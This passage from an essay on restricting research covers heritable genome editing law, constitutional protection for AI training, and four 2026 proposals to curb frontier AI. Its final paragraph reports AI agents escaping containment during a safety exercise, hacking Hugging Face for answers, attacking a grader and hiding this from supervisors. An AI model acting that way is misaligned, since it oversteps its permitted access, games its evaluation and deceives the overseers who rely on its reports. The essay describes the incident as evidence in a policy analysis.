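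### He Jiankui

Just before the Hong Kong summit, the organisers learned that He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist due to speak there, had edited human embryos and that twins had been born from them. He had tried to make the twins resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics can prevent a father from infecting his child by washing his sperm, so the twins could have been born uninfected without the editing. The summit's statement criticised the work for its weak medical grounds, poor design, secrecy and failure to protect the people involved.

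He Jiankui met neither of the 2015 conditions, and the people who wrote them could not penalise him. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) pointed out that the 2015 text was supposed to show that "the scientific community could regulate itself". According to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*, he and two collaborators had forged ethics documents. A Chinese court eventually sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because China then had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* lists China among four countries that forbade the practice only by guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws. China made it a crime in 2021.

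The 1974 letter worked partly because the few people able to do the experiments had signed it, and because their funder could turn it into a rule. By 2018 CRISPR was cheap and widely available, and He Jiankui had signed no such letter. A law might not have stopped him, because he was willing to forge documents. But he needed the help of a clinic and its staff, and a criminal statute would have given each of them a strong reason to refuse.

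Private contracts can impose some of the same limits as a ban. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses several CRISPR technologies, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using the technologies to modify the human germline. This binds companies that need a licence, but non-profit institutions can use the tools for internal research without one.

### The 2019 call for a moratorium

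In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 other scientists and ethicists, from seven countries, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium, in effect asking for the consensus condition to be restored. Lander, Berg, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and the biochemist Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker had sat on the 2015 committee, but none of them sat on the 2018 one.

"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing", published in Nature in 2019, called on governments to pledge not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, and suggested five years. A nation could then permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, assessed the case openly and found broad societal consensus at home. That consensus had to be more than a bare majority but did not require unanimity, and national authorities would judge whether it existed. The moratorium would not have covered somatic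 treatments or laboratory research that never transfers an embryo to a womb, according to the text republished by UNAM Global, a Mexican university site.

Some critics thought the proposed moratorium too weak. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* called for a binding international prohibition and described the proposal's stance on a ban as disappointing, though it accepted a moratorium as the minimum. Other critics thought the proposal too strong. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR who had helped organise both summits, worried that it would drive researchers underground. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* defended a moratorium because safety studies could continue during it, but treated consensus as a separate problem that needed its own forum.

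Governments did not adopt the proposal. If they had, the five years would have ended in 2024 without changing much for couples or scientists, because no country allowed the practice. But each government would have had to state its position on a set date.

### What the law forbids

The strongest international rule is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on human rights and biomedicine. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites it as evidence of a broad Western consensus. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is "not to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants", so it would forbid even a perfectly safe heritable cure. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* counts 29 European countries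 in the treaty. Britain and Germany never joined, but both have domestic bans. Canada makes heritable editing a crime with a maximum sentence of ten years.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited heritable editing, though five allowed for possible exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it, according to Baylis's university, Dalhousie (2020). Countries were much more divided on editing embryos for laboratory research, which 23 prohibited and 11 permitted.

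Apart from China's new criminal offence, the main change since then is in South Africa, where the 2024 research ethics guidelines set out conditions for heritable editing. Lawyers disagree about whether a statute forbids it anyway. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (2025) examines this dispute and argues that such debates often depend less on ethics than on how people read, or misread, legal texts to suit a political position.

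The United States has no statute that bans human germline editing outright. About once a year since 2015, however, Congress has attached a rider to a spending bill that bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from using its money to acknowledge any application involving a heritably modified embryo. The FDA must clear any trial of a new drug or biological product, so when an application is "deemed to have not been received", the trial cannot lawfully begin.

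The rider meets one condition of legitimacy unusually well, because it lapses unless Congress renews it. But members vote on it as part of a huge spending bill, and hardly any could defend their vote on this one sentence. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the rider and the full committee restored it within weeks, one of the few times anyone had to argue for it. Its worst feature is that it keeps the FDA from reviewing the evidence. A restriction based on safety should let officials find out whether the technique has become safe. Congress could let the FDA assess applications while keeping the final decision for itself.

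### The companies and the ten-year call

In May 2025 three bodies, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that nobody has the tools to make such editing safe within a decade, and that there is no compelling medical need for it. The three bodies also want stronger legal bans, no grants or academic rewards for unsanctioned work, and limits on access to the equipment and materials it requires. The call has no legal force and is meant to guide legislatures, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

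These organisations represent people who develop somatic therapies. A sick edited baby would damage their field's reputation, and embryo editing might one day compete with their products. They may still be right about safety, but these interests are a reason to be cautious about their claim that no compelling need exists. Somatic gene therapies can cost millions of dollars per patient, so they are little help to couples with sickle cell disease in poor countries.

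The ten-year limit is also less firm than it sounds. In *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (November 2025), ISCT opposes heritable editing until there is robust governance, a compelling medical justification and safety data across several generations of primates. A female rhesus macaque first gives birth at about four years old, so following edited monkeys until their grandchildren grow up would take about 12 years. ISCT adds that ethical concerns would remain even then.

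The November statement responded to companies that want to move sooner. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her company's plans for gene-edited babies, the first that any company had made public. The company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and she started another, Origin Genomics, which promised to work only in the United States and within the law. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (Center for Genetics and Society, 2026) reports that she has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way round the federal prohibition. Another company, Preventive, has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that in September 2026, with the American prohibition still in force, Origin was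 still testing its methods on cells, hoping to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

For now, the safety risk is enough to justify the bans. An editing error would injure a child who had no say in the decision, which is plainly harm to others. The moral objections matter because the companies are trying to make editing safe. If they succeed, legislators will have to decide whether those objections are enough to justify a ban.

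### Consent of the unborn

A child cannot agree to being edited as an embryo. In ISCT's *Roundtable Summary* (2025), participants accepted that parents can consent for an embryo, as they do for a baby who needs surgery, but worried about later generations.

How far an edit reaches can be worked out. Suppose a clinic changes one of a person's two copies of a gene, and every descendant has two children. After *n* generations there are 2ⁿ descendants, each with a chance of (1/2)ⁿ of carrying the change, so the expected number of carriers is

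2ⁿ × (1/2)ⁿ = 1.

A germline edit to one embryo passes, on average, to one person in each later generation. A mistake could therefore hurt someone two centuries from now, which is a good reason to demand more evidence than for an ordinary drug. But a few hundred edited births would hardly change the human gene pool, and descendants who knew about a bad edit could screen their own embryos for it.

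If lack of consent were a reason to ban safe edits, it would also be a reason to object to ordinary reproduction, since nobody consents to her genes and every baby is born with dozens of new mutations that neither parent has. A child who would otherwise have had a fatal disease has no obvious complaint about its removal. The objection has more force against parents who choose traits to suit their own ambitions. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued, in *The Future of Human Nature*, that parents may presume a child's agreement to avoid a grave illness but may not presume that she wants the talents they prefer. Feinberg's idea of a child's right to an open future leads to much the same conclusion. People of any faith can accept such a limit, which supports a law against some uses of editing, though not against correcting the gene for sickle cell disease.

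### Inequality

The fear that germline editing could create a genetic upper class also meets the standard of public reason, since citizens of all outlooks care about equal standing. Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the French and German ethics councils agreed in their *Joint statement on the ethics of heritable human genome editing* that such editing is permissible only if it does not increase disadvantage, discrimination or division.

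It is less clear what restrictions the concern about equality justifies. The state can pay for editing that prevents disease, which might even turn out cheaper than the alternatives. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, once estimated a cost of a few thousand dollars. A ban on such editing would then fail the proportionality test, because public funding would serve equality better. Enhancement is different because no government is likely to pay to make everyone's children taller or more intelligent, and families who bought these advantages would pass them down. Enhancement is also mostly speculative for now, because traits like intelligence depend on many genes and on the environment.

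J. Benjamin Hurlbut, the critic of scientific self-regulation, described a more immediate problem to Undark. Once some parents use a technique, others may feel obliged to follow. He imagines parents who face racial discrimination and can change the skin colour of their future child. They might find the idea abhorrent and still think that responsible parents would do it. A ban on such uses would protect those parents from a choice that other people's prejudice had forced on them. This is one of the better liberal arguments for a restriction, though it applies only to traits that society rewards or penalises.

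### Disability

Some disabled people take embryo editing to imply that lives like theirs are not worth living. They also fear that as a condition becomes rarer, other people will put less effort into ramps, treatments and schools. Both concerns are about equal citizenship, so they are public reasons.

Yet many democracies already let couples test embryos and discard those with the same conditions. If that practice is lawful, it is hard to see how this objection alone could justify banning a technique that changes the embryo and keeps it. Opponents of both practices are consistent, but their law would have to cover both. Families affected by disease also disagree among themselves, and *Human germline genome editing is illegal in Canada* asks whether the technique might be desirable to some people with rare diseases. The objection is strongest against a government that promoted editing in order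 to reduce the number of disabled people. A legislature can forbid official targets and pressure on parents, and pay for proper support, without forbidding parents to choose editing.

### Human dignity

Dignity is the broadest objection and the one official bodies rely on most. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* recounts that a bioethics committee linked to UNESCO warned that editing threatens human dignity. The ISCT made the same objection in its November 2025 statement, without defining dignity. In May 2025 the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, a research network in which Sheila Jasanoff is a leading figure, called for an international charter on technology and dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025).

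If dignity means that all people have equal worth, everyone can accept it as a reason for a ban, but the argument then depends on showing that edited people, or their unedited neighbours, would be treated as having less worth, which is again a concern about inequality and disability. If dignity means that human beings should not redesign what God or nature gave them, the objection rests on a sincere and ancient view that other reasonable citizens reject. A ban on one way of having children plausibly restricts a basic liberty, and if it does, Rawls's principle requires reasons that those citizens could accept.

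Gaus's looser version of public reason could permit a ban that rests on a mixture of religious and safety objections, and the present bans have roughly this kind of support. If editing became safe, many secular citizens would lose their reason for supporting the ban, and the religious objections could not justify it to them or to the couples who wanted treatment.

### Consensus as a condition and as a veto

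Requiring societal consensus is one way around these difficulties, because it leaves the moral question to the public. Hurlbut thinks that a technology affecting the whole species cannot be left to individual customers, and that the American rider has "held a line" while people talk. The 2015 committee also had a respectable motive for demanding consensus, which was to prevent scientists from deciding alone. The 2025 statement on superintelligence contains similar conditions.

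The 2015 statement did not specify who must agree or how agreement would be established. If every country must agree, one could block the rest, and Rosemann, Balen and colleagues (2019), in *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, regard differences in values between countries as a central problem for international governance. Opinion polls don't settle the question either. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey reported by Undark, majorities in all 20 countries favoured gene editing to treat a baby's serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. No one has created a convincing forum for reaching agreement. The World Health Organization published a governance framework in 2021 and planned to review it within three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026) found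 no published assessment by the end of 2025.

A consensus rule also weighs votes unequally. If a law needs 75 percent support, each opponent cancels out three supporters, and at 90 percent, each cancels out nine. Christiano holds that democratic authority comes from an equal say, so on his view this inequality needs a special justification. Constitutions do require large majorities for some changes, usually to protect a minority's liberty. Here the high threshold would instead protect a prohibition and block the minority who want the freedom.

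Defenders of the condition can reply that some decisions cannot be undone. That is a fair reason to move slowly, but given how genes are inherited, a small, licensed programme would probably be far more reversible than the phrase "altering human evolution" implies. Parliament could stop issuing licences at any time, and the few edits already made would stay in a few families.

Britain has shown how a democracy can decide such a question without consensus. Mitochondrial donation replaces faulty DNA that mothers pass on outside the cell nucleus, so daughters pass the replacement to their own children. The House of Commons approved it in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, after years of public consultation and reviews by scientific panels, and over objections from church leaders. The regulator then approved families case by case, and in 2025 doctors reported the first eight births. Opponents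 had an equal say in the decision and can still campaign to repeal the law.

Lander and his colleagues came closest to making the consensus condition workable, by requiring consensus only within one nation and letting that nation's authorities judge whether it had been reached. But officials who can always answer "not yet" can block editing indefinitely without having to defend their decision. A legislature could remove this veto by setting a date, having the regulator publish its view of the evidence, and then voting separately on whether to allow editing for one named disease. If members voted no, the ban would rest on their authority until the next vote, and supporters of editing would know whom they had to persuade.

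## Whether training an AI model is a protected form of research

If a parliament voted to restrict frontier AI training, the companies affected would probably go to court and argue that training a model is research, or speech, and that the constitution protects it. The strength of that argument depends first on the country, because some constitutions list freedom of research as a right, while in others lawyers have to derive it from other provisions.

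### Where the constitution names the right

Germany's Basic Law declares art, scholarship, research and teaching free. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar article, which binds EU institutions, and national governments when they carry out EU law. South Africa's constitution lists freedom of scientific research under freedom of expression, and separately gives everyone the right not to be experimented on without informed consent.

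The EU Charter and the South African constitution let legislatures limit these rights by proportionate laws. The German article contains no such permission, so German judges accept a limit only if it protects something else the constitution protects, such as life or health. A 2010 case about genetically modified crops showed that this still leaves the legislature a lot of room to restrict research.

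The government of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt asked the Federal Constitutional Court (2010) to strike down parts of the national Genetic Engineering Act. Under the Act, if pollen from a university's approved field trial drifted into a neighbour's maize, the neighbour might be unable to sell the harvest without authorisation and could claim compensation. The trial's location also went into a public online register. Saxony-Anhalt argued that the threat of such claims would make field trials difficult or even impossible for research institutions, and that the register would lead vandals to the crops.

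The judges upheld every provision. According to the court's summary, *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010), they accepted that the rules restricted freedom of research, but thought this justified because the spread of modified genes may be irreversible. Scientists had not settled the long-term effects, which the judges thought gave the legislature a particular duty of care, including towards future generations. They considered vandalism a matter for the police, and held that informing the public was a legitimate aim in its own right.

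The German court did not make the government prove that modified crops were dangerous. Scientific uncertainty widened the legislature's discretion. The ruling is less helpful to someone who wants to ban AI training, since the Act made field trials riskier and more expensive without forbidding them, and a court would examine a prohibition more closely. But the judges' point about irreversibility applies well to releasing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training and uses to produce its answers. The developer can't get the weights back once other people have downloaded them.

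A company could probably invoke Germany's constitutional right to freedom of research. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court described scientific work as any serious, planned attempt to find the truth, and that description doesn't depend on who pays the researcher.

### Speech and conduct in the United States

The US Constitution does not mention research. Lawyers who think it protects research usually rely on the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Speech here includes painting, music and some symbolic acts, but the government can regulate what people do much more freely than what they express.

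In the classic case on the boundary between speech and conduct, David O'Brien burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse in 1966 to protest against the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government wanted people to keep their cards for reasons that had nothing to do with his protest. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such laws, which must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden expression much more than that interest requires. When a law singles out speech for its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, and the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. For example, a city may limit the volume of all outdoor concerts, but not of jazz concerts alone.

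Most laboratory work is conduct rather than speech. A chemist heating a flask communicates nothing until she writes up the result. Software is harder to classify because a program is both a text that other programmers can read and learn from and a set of instructions that makes a machine do something.

American judges faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student and wanted to publish and discuss it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. It held that source code, the version of a program people write and read, can be expression, and that the licensing rule unlawfully restrained it. The ruling did not cover object code, which only a machine reads. The court then withdrew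 its opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding.

In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code is speech, in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The judges added that courts should consider what a program can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A third appeals court ruled in 2001 on a suit that film studios had brought against Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine, *2600*, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld the order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did when somebody ran it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites later cases in which judges allowed controls on software for simulating nuclear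 reactors and on files that help people make untraceable guns.

The government has far less power to stop someone publishing. Lawyers call such an order a prior restraint, and American judges presume it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. The test lawyers take from that case requires the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

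In 1979 Robert Warren, a federal judge, decided that a magazine article met this test. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the account together from interviews and public sources, but the Atomic Energy Act makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Warren blocked the article because he thought wrongly stopping it would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war that would leave nobody with any freedom. About six months later a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much the same information, the government dropped the case and the magazine published the article.

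Warren's comparison is the precautionary argument about irreversible harm in its simplest form, and its conclusion depends on how likely the article was to help anyone build a bomb. Knowing the principle is a small part of building one, which also requires plutonium or enriched uranium and a large industrial effort. His order is weak authority because no higher court reviewed it, and it did not keep the secret.

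### Papers, code, weights and training runs

A government worried about AI might try to stop people from publishing a paper, sharing code, releasing a model's weights or running a large training computation. A paper on how to train models more cheaply is fully protected speech, so the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test to block its publication. A general fear that AI is advancing too fast would not meet that test.

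Training code is mostly written in Python, which engineers read, discuss and teach, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects it. After *Corley*, that protection would only weakly cover what the code does when it runs. A state could plausibly ban distributing a tool built to strip safeguards from AI models, but would struggle to justify stopping a student from posting an ordinary training script.

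Lawyers disagree much more about whether the First Amendment protects model weights. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein set out one side in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 reply to critics of SB 1047, the California bill on large models. They argue that weights cannot be anyone's message, because a machine adjusts the billions of numbers automatically and nobody can read them. They also argue that a model's answers don't express its makers' views, since the makers want it to be able to produce almost any statement, including many they would reject. They see a model as a tool for expression, which the First Amendment protects less than speech, so they think courts should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. They compare this to a state banning open fires in a dry summer, which it may do even though protesters then can't burn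 effigies. They accept that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis replied that a model being unreadable proves little, because nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. He argues that developers choose and weight huge amounts of writing, and that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated curating other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do it on a vast scale. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis concludes that laws on the size, design or distribution of language models need strict scrutiny, though he thinks some could pass it, and he would let governments regulate dangerous uses more freely.

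He is right about unreadability, and his argument is strong against a law that dictates which texts a developer may use, as China's rules in effect do. It is weaker against a limit on size, which leaves the developer free to choose any texts and favour any point of view. The argument also leaves out much of what weights do. A model trained partly on newspaper editorials may be able to write working malware, which a collection of editorials can't do. If courts follow *Corley* and look at function, a rule confined to dangerous abilities should face intermediate scrutiny.

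The training computation is further from speech than the weights are. John Villasenor, who teaches engineering and law, has made the best-known case for protecting it. He sees "a good (though untested) argument" for a First Amendment right to train a large model on lawfully gathered data (quoted in Rinehart, 2024, *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*). In Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, Villasenor considers a law that caps the size of models. Its defenders would call it a limit on computation, with only incidental effects on artists and writers. He grants that some computing expresses nothing, such as the calculations that steer a driverless car. But people use generative models largely to make text, images and music, so a cap might fall mainly on expression.

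A 1983 Supreme Court case helps the argument for protecting AI training. Minnesota had taxed the paper and ink that publishers used, exempting the first $100,000 a year, so only a few large newspapers paid. The Court struck the tax down, although it found no sign that the state wanted to punish anyone's opinions. A cap on computation that caught only the few largest AI developers would look similar. But Minnesota wanted revenue and could have raised it by taxing businesses in general, whereas a government that thinks the largest models are the most dangerous has no equivalent rule that treats everyone alike. By this comparison, officials would still have to show that larger models are more dangerous. If small models became just as dangerous, a cap that applied only to large ones would be hard to defend.

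### Licensing the work or keeping it secret

Mark and Scher compared two policies that the US government might adopt to prevent an AI catastrophe. Under the first, a developer would need official approval before training a model, releasing its weights or selling access to it, much as aircraft makers and drug companies need approval for their products. Under the second, the government would classify dangerous AI research as it classifies nuclear research.

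They expect licensing to survive in court. Even if judges decided that AI is speech, they would see a licence as an administrative restraint, which is lawful if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government carries the burden of justifying a refusal. Classification would fare much worse, because enforcing it means stopping people from publishing, and in 2025 the government had no evidence about AI comparable to what it knew about nuclear weapons. They warn that if the First Amendment covers AI development, an outright moratorium would come close to a classic prior restraint.

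Mark and Scher expect a court's view of the government's reasons for restricting AI training to depend on the danger the government cites. In 2010 the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop a human rights group from teaching peaceful ways of settling disputes to organisations the government had listed as terrorist, without requiring proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher think a court could reason similarly about models that help people make biological weapons, but might find the fear of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

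Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, so their optimism about licensing deserves some caution. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls the analysis a starting point. But the contrast they draw between licensing and classification is convincing, though odd for a liberal. Licensing forbids the work until an official agrees, while classification lets it continue in secret. American law treats classification more severely because the law protects communication and has no separate category for inquiry. Mill's argument from fallibility gives some support to that ranking, since secrecy keeps a result from everyone who might correct it.

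A president probably could not impose either policy alone. Rinehart found that neither the emergency powers nor the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, clearly authorises stopping AI development. Congress would probably have to vote, which is a good thing if the authority of a restriction comes from citizens' equal say.

### State laws and the xAI lawsuit

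Some American legislators want to settle the matter by statute. Montana became the first state with a "right to compute" law in April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). When a state restriction on the private use of computing resources for lawful purposes infringes rights to property and expression, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires the restriction to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which amounts to strict scrutiny. ALEC, a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, approves of such laws because they make the government justify new burdens in advance.

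Montana's Right to Compute Act defines computing resources to include analog tools that store information, so it arguably covers even a filing cabinet. Its protection is limited, however. It binds only state and local government, does not affect federal law, and can be repealed by a later legislature. It also protects only lawful purposes, so if a statute made certain training runs unlawful, the right might no longer cover them. An earlier version would also have required shutdowns of critical infrastructure controlled by AI. Montana Free Press' tracker page *Senate Bill 212* (2025) still describes that requirement, but the final text asks operators only for a risk management policy. New Hampshire considered a similar right in 2026, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026) records that the bill did not become law.

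The most important pending case challenges a California law, AB 2013, which since 1 January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect, arguing that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets is a taking of its property. California replies that the summaries are facts about a product, which help customers choose.

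In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for xAI would not finally settle the constitutional claims.

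Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers opposing xAI fear a broad ruling in the case could also undermine laws in California, Illinois and New York that make AI developers disclose safety information, though they think such a ruling is unlikely. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually sues governments on behalf of speakers, has sided with California. It argues in its brief, described in the Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that accurate information about a commercial product helps people make decisions as consumers and as citizens. The German judges reasoned in much the same way about the register of field trials.

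### The EU's exemption for research

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two exemptions for research. One covers AI models developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university that trains a model to study how machines learn grammar can rely on the first exemption. A company building a commercial chatbot can rely only on the second, and only until it launches the chatbot.

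The EU AI Act exempts research on an AI model until the model is launched. This suits large AI models less well than products that can do harm only once they are sold, because an AI agent with internet access can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The Act partly accounts for this. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer who learns that a model will exceed this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. But a model that a company keeps entirely for its own use may fall outside the Act.

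### Whether commercial training counts as inquiry

Both the EU's exemptions and the American cases depend on whether a company training a model is doing the kind of activity that freedom of research exists to protect, and no statute can settle that question. The company does learn something from training, because engineers can't predict exactly what a larger model will be able to do and often can find out only by training it.

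One test of whether a training run is research is whether the developer would still do it if it could keep everything it learned but had to delete the model. Few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on those terms. A university group studying how models learn arithmetic might well accept them, because it wants the knowledge. By this test, a large commercial run is mostly manufacturing, and the smaller experiments in which engineers work out how to do it are closer to research. The test is imperfect, since astronomers would also refuse to build a telescope and then scrap it, and AI models are increasingly instruments of discovery too. That gives scientists a good claim to use the models, but it gives developers a weaker claim to be exempt from safety rules, since astronomers also need planning permission to build a telescope.

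Profit is a poor reason to deny research protection. Newspapers are protected even though they are businesses, and a drug company's chemist can correct a mistaken belief as well as a professor can. Still, Mark and Scher expect American courts to give commercial research somewhat less protection than academic research. The better reason for giving it less is that a company's interests influence what it looks for and reports, which is also a reason to have outsiders check its results.

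Very few organisations can afford the largest training runs, so a right to conduct them needs to be justified by what it does for everyone else. Press freedom has a similar justification. The American journalist A.J. Liebling joked that it is guaranteed only to those who own a press, but most people accept this because they can read what the owners print.

Secrecy makes that justification hard to give. Mill's and Polanyi's arguments both depend on people being able to see one another's results, and outsiders cannot refute or build on a result that a company keeps to itself. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". That is a good reason to protect a trade secret, but it is nearly the opposite of the reason for protecting science, which is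 that others can test and use the results.

Defenders can answer that the secrecy is only partial. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and anyone with a subscription can test what a finished model does. University scientists also keep their results to themselves until they publish. These fair points suggest that a company's claim to protection should be stronger the more it publishes. A company that releases its methods and lets independent researchers examine its models contributes to shared research even if it also makes money. Some developers withhold their methods because they think them dangerous, which may be responsible. But a developer who gives that reason has conceded that the work could harm others, and has no good grounds for hiding it from a regulator who can keep it confidential.

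Companies that make products also have rights, and a state that wants to stop them must still show a risk of harm to others and choose a proportionate measure. But a secret commercial training run lacks most of the further protection that inquiry deserves, which is the margin *T* that Cohen's rule adds before the state may act. The state would have to meet that margin if a restriction reached beyond the companies' runs, for example by limiting computation so tightly that university laboratories could not train their own models, or by preventing outsiders from studying the companies' models for faults.

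## Whether current proposals to restrict frontier AI training pass the test

Even if a secret commercial training run has no special protection as research, a state that wants to restrict it must show that the run endangers others and choose a proportionate measure. By December 2026, politicians, campaigners and AI companies had made proposals detailed enough to judge by that standard. Four of them cover most of the range, from a criminal ban to a blocking power so narrow that officials might never use it.

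### The four proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled the strictest of the four proposals in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a law that would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. A person who tried to get round it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves it. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and set up a way to review models. After that, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

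In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a one-sentence statement, which has no legal force, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there must be "strong public buy-in" (quoted in a draft bill on data centres, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

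Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes a law requiring companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to let the government or testers it licenses test their models, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extended the wait, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. The government could also block a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

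Anthropic had already circulated its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) describes the bill's central provision, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

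| Proposal | What it would stop | Who would decide | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development for a time | Congress, then a new federal department | For the pause, a working regulator with rules. For the ban, only repeal |
| 2025 statement | Superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
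| Amodei's plan | Using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and any training or release that is too dangerous | A government agency | The wait ends after 60 to 90 days unless the agency extends it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Release or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The judge's order |

### The evidence of danger

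Supporters of all four proposals want to prevent a catastrophe, and few aims are more important. But if an imagined danger were enough, a government could justify any restriction, so a court would also want evidence that the danger is real.

The best-known incident came in the summer of 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. They acknowledged in messages to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei adds that they attacked targets unrelated to the task and tried to break into the system that graded them.

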